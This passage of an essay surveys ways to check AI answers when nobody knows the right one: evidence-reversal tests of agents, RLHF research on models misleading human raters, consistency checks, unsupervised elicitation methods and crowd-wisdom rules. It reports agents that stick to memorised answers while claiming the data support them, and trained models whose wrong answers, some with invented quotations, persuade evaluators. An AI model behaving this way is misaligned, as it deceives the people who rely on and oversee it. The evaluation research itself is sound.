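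All 16 runs on this question, by six agents, were right on the original data. After the swap, 11 still answered PECAM1 and earned full marks, while the five that answered PAX7, as the swapped data indicated, earned none. Only three runs, all by the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, both answered PAX7 after the swap and reported that the data could not settle the question once the gene was deleted.

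Zhang and Li use this double requirement to define *evidence-grounded accuracy*. A right answer counts only if the agent also follows the reversed evidence, and responds to the withdrawn evidence by changing its answer or stating that the data cannot decide. These are the results for the five agents that they ran three times on each version:

| Agent | Right with the data | Right without the data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
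|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the three Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%. Erratic answers don't explain the low figure, because the agents gave the same answer on the intact version as on the original 98% of the time, which is also how often they repeated an answer when nothing had changed.

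Haiku had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. This may be chance, since there were only 18 questions. Part of Haiku's lead also came from switching answers after evidence was withdrawn, without mentioning that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires the agent to report the missing evidence, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

### Memory or good judgement?

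The agents that stuck to PECAM1 may not have done anything wrong. The gene is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and a biologist who found PAX7 in its place might suspect that somebody had mixed up the labels. Sonnet reasoned this way about another question, where the data showed the gene RHO as most active in the eye's cone cells. Because RHO belongs to the rods, Sonnet concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated". It was right that something was off, since Zhang and Li had moved the measurements.

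Zhang and Li accept that distrusting surprising data can be good practice, but point out that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that a biologist would find unremarkable, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types. So good judgement probably explains some of the refusals, but not most.

The multiple-choice format explains another part of the result. After a withdrawal, agents had no option that meant "the data cannot decide", so choosing the most likely answer was sensible. When the researchers added such an option, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the withdrawn cases and never on the original data. Their share of credit for the old answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

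The low scores could also have meant that the agents were bad at analysing data. To test this, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, so that the agents could not rely on what they remembered about PECAM1. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%. With the codes, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could evidently analyse the data all along, but they often went by what they remembered instead.

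This is fairly encouraging for new research questions, because a model can't have memorized an answer that nobody has found. But its training may still strongly favour one answer. A model that has never processed either battery plan has been trained on a great deal of text about both chemistries, and the laboratory can't hide the chemistries' names without hiding information that a good judge would use.

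An answer can also follow the evidence and still be wrong. In a separate test with artificial genetics data, Opus had to estimate the difference between two groups. The true value was 2.40, and Opus gave 1.87. After the researchers swapped the groups, the true value became −2.40 and Opus gave −1.87. Opus responded correctly to the swap, but its estimates were too far off to earn any marks.

Model graders did not make up for the weaknesses of the answer key. When Opus graded the records of other runs with the original key, a run that followed the reversed data had only about a 12% chance of outscoring one that did not. This rose to 83% when the researchers told Opus that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer. The agents' self-reports were more informative than one might expect. After a reversal, the agent claimed that the data fully supported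 its answer in 84% of the runs that followed the data, compared with 13% of those that kept the old answer. But the researchers could establish that the self-reports were informative only because they knew what the reversed data supported.

### How fluent answers have misled people

People mistook fluent replies for understanding long before language models could analyse data. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words and returned stock replies. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" This reply depended only on the word "father". Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

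Language models later made this kind of mistake possible on questions of fact. In 2023 many developers were training small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues made several such copies for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which model had written each one. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

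The copies had learned the style very well. Training raised the share of answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy did too 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. But on a test of factual questions, the larger copy's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the copy wrote an introduction, a tidy list of differences and a summary, and got everything wrong. GPT-4's judgements showed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

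Copying sometimes improved competence, though. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model only on ChatGPT's answers to short factual questions, its score rose from 20 to 27. We therefore can't tell whether a model is competent just from how it was trained. Today's models are far more capable than these copies, so the experiment is mainly useful as a warning about the raters, who missed a large difference in knowledge because the style was right.

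Training on human approval could make this worse. In the standard method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human evaluators, who had three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a computer program. For the texts, the researchers used two versions of the predicted rating.

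| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Texts, ratings specific to the task | 41% | 65% |
| Texts, general ratings of chatbots | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. Some of their wrong answers contained invented quotations and statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that the evaluators wrote.

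Researchers often cited this as evidence of what ordinary training does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious problems in the code. The program cut the texts so short that, by their estimate, about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that predicted the ratings did not see the text. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and would not have been rewarded for doing so.

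Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the version with general ratings, using a newer model and giving both models the full text. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters don't have time to read everything either, though their paper had not mentioned this.

The critics did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes are more persuasive than before. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They still think that training on approval can teach models to mislead people, but their results undermine the size of the effect and the claim that it arises under normal conditions. The original experiment is perhaps better evidence about a narrower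 case, in which neither the model nor the rater can find out the truth and training can reward only plausibility. That is an unrealistic way to train a model to answer questions about a text it could read, but it is close to the situation on questions that nothing independent can settle.

### When the imitation never fails

If imitation is a problem because it breaks down when the evidence changes, then an imitation that never broke down would seem as good as competence. Turing (1950) took roughly this view when answering the objection that a machine could write a sonnet without understanding it. He pointed out that examiners already question students in person to find out whether they understand something or have "learnt it parrot fashion".

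In Turing's example, an examiner asks a poet why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day, and whether "a spring day" would do as well. The poet replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the poet explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question changes one thing, so a memorised answer would soon stop fitting. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, few people would still dismiss it as a simple trick.

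Zhang and Li take a similar approach to testing agents. They define a grounded answer by how changes in the data affect it, regardless of how the agent arrives at it.

Block argues that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, so behaviour alone is not enough, even if it includes everything the system would do in circumstances that never arise. His counterexample is a machine whose makers have given it a table of every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation in the table that begins like the one so far and types the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, but only by looking up its replies. Block doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently.

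Philosophers still disagree about this. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store a reply to every possible input. Even if the judge typed just 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ possible inputs, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. A real system that copes with a wide variety of new questions must therefore have a more compact way of finding answers. That is a reason to take success on many unforeseen changes seriously, although the more compact method could still be a shortcut.

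Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a machine's verdicts has less reason to care how it works. A table with the right answer for every possible state of the evidence would be as safe to rely on as a brilliant scientist, and in that sense Turing's side of the argument is correct. But somebody would have to fill in the table, and Block's machine contains replies that sound sensible, which are not always true. For a question that nobody can answer, the machine's makers could enter only what an intelligent person would be likely to say, which is the same kind of answer the human simulator gives.

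An examiner can tell competence from imitation only in a subject he understands. Turing's examiner can recognise a good reply about sonnets, and the doctor in Plato's dialogue can expose a medical pretender, because each knows the subject. "Holds up under every change of evidence" is a good definition of competence, but an examiner can observe only whether an answer holds up under the changes he has thought of and knows how to assess.

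### When nobody can work out the new answer

The BAISBench collection has 193 questions of this type, but Zhang and Li found only 22 that a statistic could decide from the data supplied. They dropped four because the original data did not support the official answer. In one, two cell types were tied on the relevant measurement, and in another, the gene given as the answer was missing from the files. That left 18 questions, about 9% of the collection, even though every question in it came from a published study with data attached. Only four of the ten public problems in the artificial genetics test allowed a change with an exactly known effect.

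The laboratory's director would have a harder time with her battery plans. If she swaps the test results and the model still prefers the same plan, it may have ignored the results, or it may have good reason to think the plan's cheaper materials matter more. She doesn't know which plan is better, either before or after the swap. She could try a more extreme change, such as giving the preferred plan's cells a life of two days. A model that still recommended that plan would clearly be ignoring the results. She could also delete the results and see whether the model recommends the same plan just as confidently. These tests would catch a model that ignores the results, but they would reveal little about whether a model that uses them weighs the evidence correctly.

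A hospital deciding which of two patients gets an intensive-care bed could swap their ages and see whether the model's recommendation changes. But people disagree about whether age should count, so they would also disagree about whether the recommendation should change. The hospital could more easily change something everyone considers irrelevant, such as the patients' names, and check that the recommendation stays the same. That would test whether the model is consistent, but not whether it gives age the right weight.

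Reversing the evidence also can't distinguish the honest reporter from the human simulator. If a biologist can calculate that the new data point to PAX7, a model that predicts what she will believe will also answer PAX7. The two reporters would give different answers only when the biologist's calculation misleads her, and she would then mark the honest answer wrong.

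## Internal consistency as a substitute for a referee

A hospital might ask a model which of two patients should get an intensive-care bed, then ask again with only the patients' names changed. If the model now recommends the other patient, something has gone wrong, regardless of who should get the bed. *Internal consistency* is the absence of contradictions among a model's answers to related questions. True answers can't contradict one another, so a contradiction reveals an error even without an answer key.

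Looking for contradictions is a good way to find mistakes. Some researchers have gone further, searching for a consistent set of answers and treating it as true. This is much riskier, because false answers can also be consistent with one another.

### Checks that need no answer key

The simplest check compares a claim with its negation. The probability that a pension fund will still be solvent in 2070 and the probability that it won't must add up to 1:

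P(A) + P(not A) = 1

The probabilities a model gives to a claim and to its negation should add up to 100%. If it gives 70% and 50%, at least one figure is too high, though the check doesn't show which. Figures of 70% and 30% pass the check, but both may still be badly wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built checks of this kind for chess, forecasting and legal decisions. Each check uses questions whose right answers must be related in a particular way, whatever those answers are. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through.

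Chess programs play far better than any person, so no human can referee their assessment of a difficult position. But even a beginner can see that turning a board around doesn't change who is winning, as long as it has no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, a program that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 0.6% of cases, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. The researchers also compared Leela's scores before and after its recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, but at 0% after the recommended move, which allowed White to force checkmate.

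Such consistency failures were rare in random samples, but an algorithm that searched for them found up to nine times as many. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations before scoring a position only reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

The language models of 2023 were much less consistent when they made forecasts. The table gives the share of tests in which they broke a rule by a wide margin.

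| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts that can only move one way do so (the 100-metre record never gets slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For the legal test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records, and then asked again with the records altered. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. Lawyers may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail, but it would be hard to defend granting it only if his record were worse.

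These models are long out of date, but the checks work on any model. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model that passes them may still be untrustworthy, because the checks can miss mistakes. For example, a judge that always picks the longer research plan would pass most such checks.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Consistency might be evidence of accuracy even if it doesn't guarantee it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using questions about events in mid-2024 whose outcomes they knew but the models did not.

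They measured inconsistency by how much money a bettor could be sure of making from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election. A bettor could sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and one paying $1 if the Republicans do. He would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, so he would be sure of making at least 20 cents.

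The researchers compared this with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not). A lower score is better. Over all ten of their checks, inconsistency and Brier scores had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and on the exact measure of inconsistency. So the more consistent forecasters did tend to be more accurate. The most informative check was one on conditional probabilities:

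P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Failures on this check correlated with the Brier score at 0.69 to 0.92. The simple negation check was unreliable. Its correlation was at least 0.60 on questions from forecasting websites but negative on questions based on news articles, where forecasters that did better on the check tended to be slightly less accurate.

Part of the overall correlation arises because better models are better at most things, including consistency and forecasting. The researchers therefore also tested whether making a model more consistent improved its forecasts. They asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until a bettor could no longer profit from them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something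 similar with GPT-4. When they told it to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of large failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check but rose from 58.8% to 68.6% on the last rule in the table.

A forecaster that gives every claim a 50% probability is useless, but it passes negation and rewording checks perfectly, because its probabilities for a claim and its negation always add up to 100% and rewording a claim never changes its probability. If a developer rewards a model for passing such checks, its forecasts may become more accurate, or they may only become better at passing. Consistency is therefore better evidence of good judgement when nobody has trained or adjusted the model to be consistent.

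### When a readable solution must be the right one

Sometimes a solution that fits is almost certainly right. In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter with another one throughout the message. If a codebreaker finds a key that turns 200 letters of gibberish into a sensible report about troop movements, he doesn't need to ask the writer whether it is right.

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long a message has to be for this to hold. He called this length the *unicity distance*:

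unicity distance = bits in the key / redundancy per letter

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. There are about 4 × 10²⁶, or 2^88.4, ways to rearrange the alphabet, so the key contains about 88.4 bits. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, but a letter in ordinary English carries only about 1.5 because the surrounding letters make it easier to guess. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy. Dividing 88.4 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters.

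Each extra letter cuts the number of wrong keys that still produce readable English by a factor of about nine. At 30 letters, the expected number of readable but wrong solutions is about 1 in 200, and at 40 letters about 1 in 800 billion. Well below 28 letters, there are usually several readable solutions.

The longer the key, the longer the message a codebreaker needs to identify the right solution. Suppose the coded message is WNAIW, and the writer shifted each letter along the alphabet by its own secret amount. No codebreaker could tell whether it meant WATER, RIVER or any other five-letter word, because for every such word there is a set of shifts that turns it into WNAIW.

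In autumn 2026, people used AI models to solve many old ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve, in six hours, a coded letter from 1809 that was written on Napoleon's orders and had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. Others can check a solution like this without trusting Astra, by applying the key themselves and seeing whether the whole letter makes sense.

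Solvers need to count the size of the key honestly. Codes of that period often used hundreds of numbers to stand for letters, syllables and whole words, so a solution needs more text to support it. A number that appears only once, perhaps for somebody's name, may stay uncertain even when the rest of the letter is clear. A solver who also assumes a misspelling or an abbreviation wherever it helps is in effect using a longer key, and with enough exceptions he can make almost any text readable. This danger is greater with language models because they are very good at finding a plausible reading.

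Consistency alone does not solve a substitution cipher. Each of the 4 × 10²⁶ keys replaces letters consistently, but almost all of them produce gibberish. The codebreaker rules out the wrong keys by checking whether the result is readable English, so the knowledge of English he had before he saw the message acts as a kind of referee.

### Many coherent moralities

Consistency usually constrains the answers to moral and political questions less than it constrains the solution to a cipher, where more text eliminates wrong keys because they start to produce nonsense. One hospital could always give the intensive-care bed to the younger patient, another to whoever arrived first, and a third could draw lots. Each rule answers every case without contradicting itself, so a thousand more cases would eliminate none of the rules and only produce more disagreements between them.

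The hospital could also require that a rule fit judgements nearly everyone shares, such as that the bed should not go to the highest bidder. This eliminates some rules, just as requiring readable English eliminates some keys. But people share too few such judgements to leave only one rule, and nearly everyone in a society can share a mistaken one, as when people took slavery for granted. A moral realist may still hope that only one system would survive enough scrutiny. Even if that is true, consistent moral answers don't show that a model has found that system.

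Checking for consistency can still expose mistakes in someone's moral reasoning. If an ethics committee says that age should never matter but keeps choosing patients because they are younger, it has to give up either the principle or some of the decisions.

### Regnault's thermometers

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how physicists in the early nineteenth century had to choose between mercury, alcohol and air thermometers without knowing the right readings. The thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had set the scale, but not at other temperatures. Physicists couldn't tell which substance expanded evenly as it got hotter without a thermometer they already trusted. Collins has described the same circle for gravitational-wave detectors.

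In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by assuming only that a body has one temperature at a time. If a type of thermometer is correct, two thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same bath. Mercury thermometers failed this test. Those made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees above 300°C, because the glass expanded too. Air thermometers kept agreeing closely even when Regnault changed the density of the air inside.

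Regnault therefore preferred the air thermometer. His test had ruled out a worse instrument, but he understood that it had not proved the air thermometer correct, since all air thermometers could share the same error. Later physicists compared them with a temperature scale derived from the theory of heat and found that they were slightly off. Regnault's test was demanding because he varied things that might well have caused a disagreement, such as the glass and the density of the air. If he had compared only identical mercury thermometers, they would have passed.

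### Searching inside a model for consistent answers

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use consistency to find true answers rather than only to catch false ones. A model may produce false statements even when it has the information to do better, for instance because it learned to imitate text that contains common misconceptions. The researchers therefore looked at the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes a text. They hoped to find a pattern in these numbers that tracks whether a statement is true, without giving the computer any right answers.

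Their method, contrast-consistent search, works like this:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations. Subtract the average of the "Yes" group from each "Yes" statement and the average of the "No" group from each "No" statement, so that the words themselves no longer separate the groups.
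3. Set up a *probe*, a simple formula that converts the activations for a statement into a probability that it is true.
4. Adjust the probe until its probabilities for each pair are as consistent and as confident as possible.

If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of p and the "No" statement a probability of q, the last step makes this quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

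[p − (1 − q)]² + [min(p, q)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 50% every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

The researchers tried this on ten sets of questions, covering topics such as common sense and whether a review was positive. The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on the right answers. In another test, the researchers gave a model a prompt full of wrong answers, which it tended to imitate. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall.

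The method can't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the quantity above unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which requires an answer key, though they also outlined a way to choose without one.

### The proof that any feature will do

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can be consistent in this way. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to have this consistency.

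For any such feature, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe sets p = h and q = 1 − h, the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. In the letter-count example, the probe therefore gets a perfect score although its answers depend only on the number of letters.

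This proves that such a probe would score perfectly, but not that the search would find it. A simple probe may be unable to count letters from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore ran experiments to see what the method finds in practice.

The researchers took film reviews that the method could sort quite well into positive and negative, then added "Banana" to a random half of them and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. When the researchers inserted the opinion of a fictional reviewer called Alice, again at random, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. As the researchers point out, these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, without representing anyone's beliefs.

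In a less artificial test, the method had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies but stayed accurate on other topics.

Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features that resemble truth, so people could examine them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs are also largely consistent. More logical checks would probably eliminate "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of a sensible person who is wrong. The human simulator in the story of the diamond would also pass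 these checks, because it reports what one person would believe.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added another requirement to logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label a large set of claims as true or false. It then looks for the set of labels with the highest score U:

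U = α × M − C

M measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum, over all claims, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a claim's label after seeing the other claims with their labels. If the labels all follow an idea that the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic, each one is easy to predict from the rest. C counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true. α sets how much M counts relative to C.

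Predictability alone isn't enough, because the model could label everything "true" and then predict every label easily. The penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this.

A computer can't try every possible set of labels, since even 100 claims have more than 10³⁰. ICM instead searches step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
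3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the claims involved and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, sometimes keep it anyway, but less often when the fall is large or the search is far along.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and then train the model on the finished labels.

Keeping some changes for the worse helps the search escape poor early choices. The researchers tested the result on three datasets. In GSM8K, the model had to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. In TruthfulQA, it had to recognise false answers based on common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it had to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless.

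| Collection | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on labels from outside | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the outside labels were the correct answers. For Alpaca, they came from individual human raters, and the researchers scored the results against the majority vote of four people. ICM's labels were therefore almost as useful as the correct answers in the first two cases and more useful than individual human ratings in the third. In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. After training on ICM's labels, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

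Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. ICM did no better than guessing, because the researchers' preference couldn't be inferred from the poems. ICM can only find ideas that are already *salient* in the model, meaning prominent enough to shape its predictions without anyone pointing them out.

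In the case of the laboratory's battery plans, the model may represent very clearly what reviewers like in a research plan and only faintly which plans work. ICM could then label all the plans by what reviewers like. The labels would be predictable and free of contradictions, and the laboratory could not easily notice the substitution.

### How much of the success was due to coherence?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues re-examined these results in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) and found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. One was to ask the model about each claim, correct any contradictions among its answers and train it on the corrected answers. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this almost matched training on a similar number of outside labels. On Alpaca, even showing the model a few examples with random labels worked about as well as showing it correctly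 labelled ones, so the model evidently needed little more than a hint about the task.

With more than ten times as many examples, training on outside labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while the simple methods gained less or nothing. The researchers did not test whether ICM would also gain less from the additional examples.

They also suspect that TruthfulQA gave away some of its answers. In their account, the consistency rule required two answers to a question to get the same label whenever they had the same label in the answer key. This revealed which answers belonged together, though not which ones were true. If a question had five false answers and the model labelled one of them false because it was absurd, the rule would lead it to label the other four false too.

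ICM was difficult to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. They could see the drop because they had an answer key. Someone using ICM on questions without known answers would not have known that the labels had got worse, or when to stop the search.

### When something is easier to find than the truth

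Much the same team then built harder tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most salient feature of the data, true and false claims were about equally common, and every claim had a definite answer.

They tested contrast-consistent search, several other probes and *bootstrapping*, but not ICM itself. Bootstrapping is a relative of ICM that needs less compute, in which the model labels some claims and then uses them as examples when it labels the next batch. They also tried an *easy-to-hard* method, which trains a probe on simple, correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will also work on harder questions. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which were small by 2026 standards and had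 to answer without reasoning first.

In one test, the researchers added a note to each GSM8K problem that someone agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Other people's opinions thus lowered accuracy the most, and they are also the distraction a model is most likely to encounter in real use.

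Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website. The statements' accuracy was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. The prompt asked for accuracy, but almost every method, including the easy-to-hard one, sorted the statements more by political leaning. Only certain combinations of many probes avoided this problem, and they did not avoid it reliably on a different collection of comments.

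Unbalanced data had mixed effects. On GSM8K, contrast-consistent search did about as well or better when all its training examples were wrong solutions, but clearly worse when they were all correct. The researchers also tested the methods on detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

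When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard method scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger model, because it never used the unbalanced examples, but 0.67 with the smaller one. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), also reports that the methods given no right answers already did poorly on balanced data, partly because they reacted to features such as answer length.

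The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. Ideally, a method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics, where 50% means it was about equally confident on both. Neither the methods given no right answers nor the easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

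Mixing school mathematics with politics is artificial, and some of the poor scores arose because a method had only learned to tell the two subjects apart. But the bootstrapping result is what one would expect if a method looks only for coherence. Liberal and conservative positions each form a fairly coherent set. A method that picks one set has probably picked the one that was more salient in the model, and its confidence is not evidence that this set is right.

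Canavan and colleagues found all this by comparing the methods' labels with answers they already had. They warn that where nobody has such answers, a method's inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". They recommend testing new methods on data with deliberate traps like these, but add that real tasks may contain other, unforeseen traps.

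## Mutual prediction, and debate before a weaker judge

Consistency checks compare a model's answers with one another. Two other methods use several answerers. In *mutual prediction*, an answer is scored by how much it helps predict others' answers. In *debate*, two models criticize each other's answers in front of a judge who may know far less than they do. Both methods are meant to work even if nobody involved knows the right answer beforehand.

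### The surprisingly popular answer

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia, because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city in that state. When a group of MIT students were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, only a third got it right, according to RetailWire, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. Giving more weight to confident voters does not help either, because people who get it wrong are about as sure as people who get it right.

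Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to pick the right answer when only a minority know it. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. They then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who think it is expect almost everyone to agree, and people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so both groups predict a lot of yes votes. The actual yes vote falls short of the average prediction, so the method chooses "no".

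The researchers compare this with a question that the majority answers correctly, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In their simplified model of the two questions, people know how many yes votes to expect for each possible answer, but not which answer is correct. They start out slightly favouring yes for Philadelphia and no for Columbia, and each then receives one private piece of evidence.

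| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes to expect if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes to expect if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, but the right answers differ, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, however many people take part. The predictions differ between the two questions, and they point to the right answer each time.

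Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 questions. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also helped with pricing artworks. When shown a picture worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all relied on the same true belief, that expensive pictures are rare, and the vote counted that belief once per person. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the panel voted for it.

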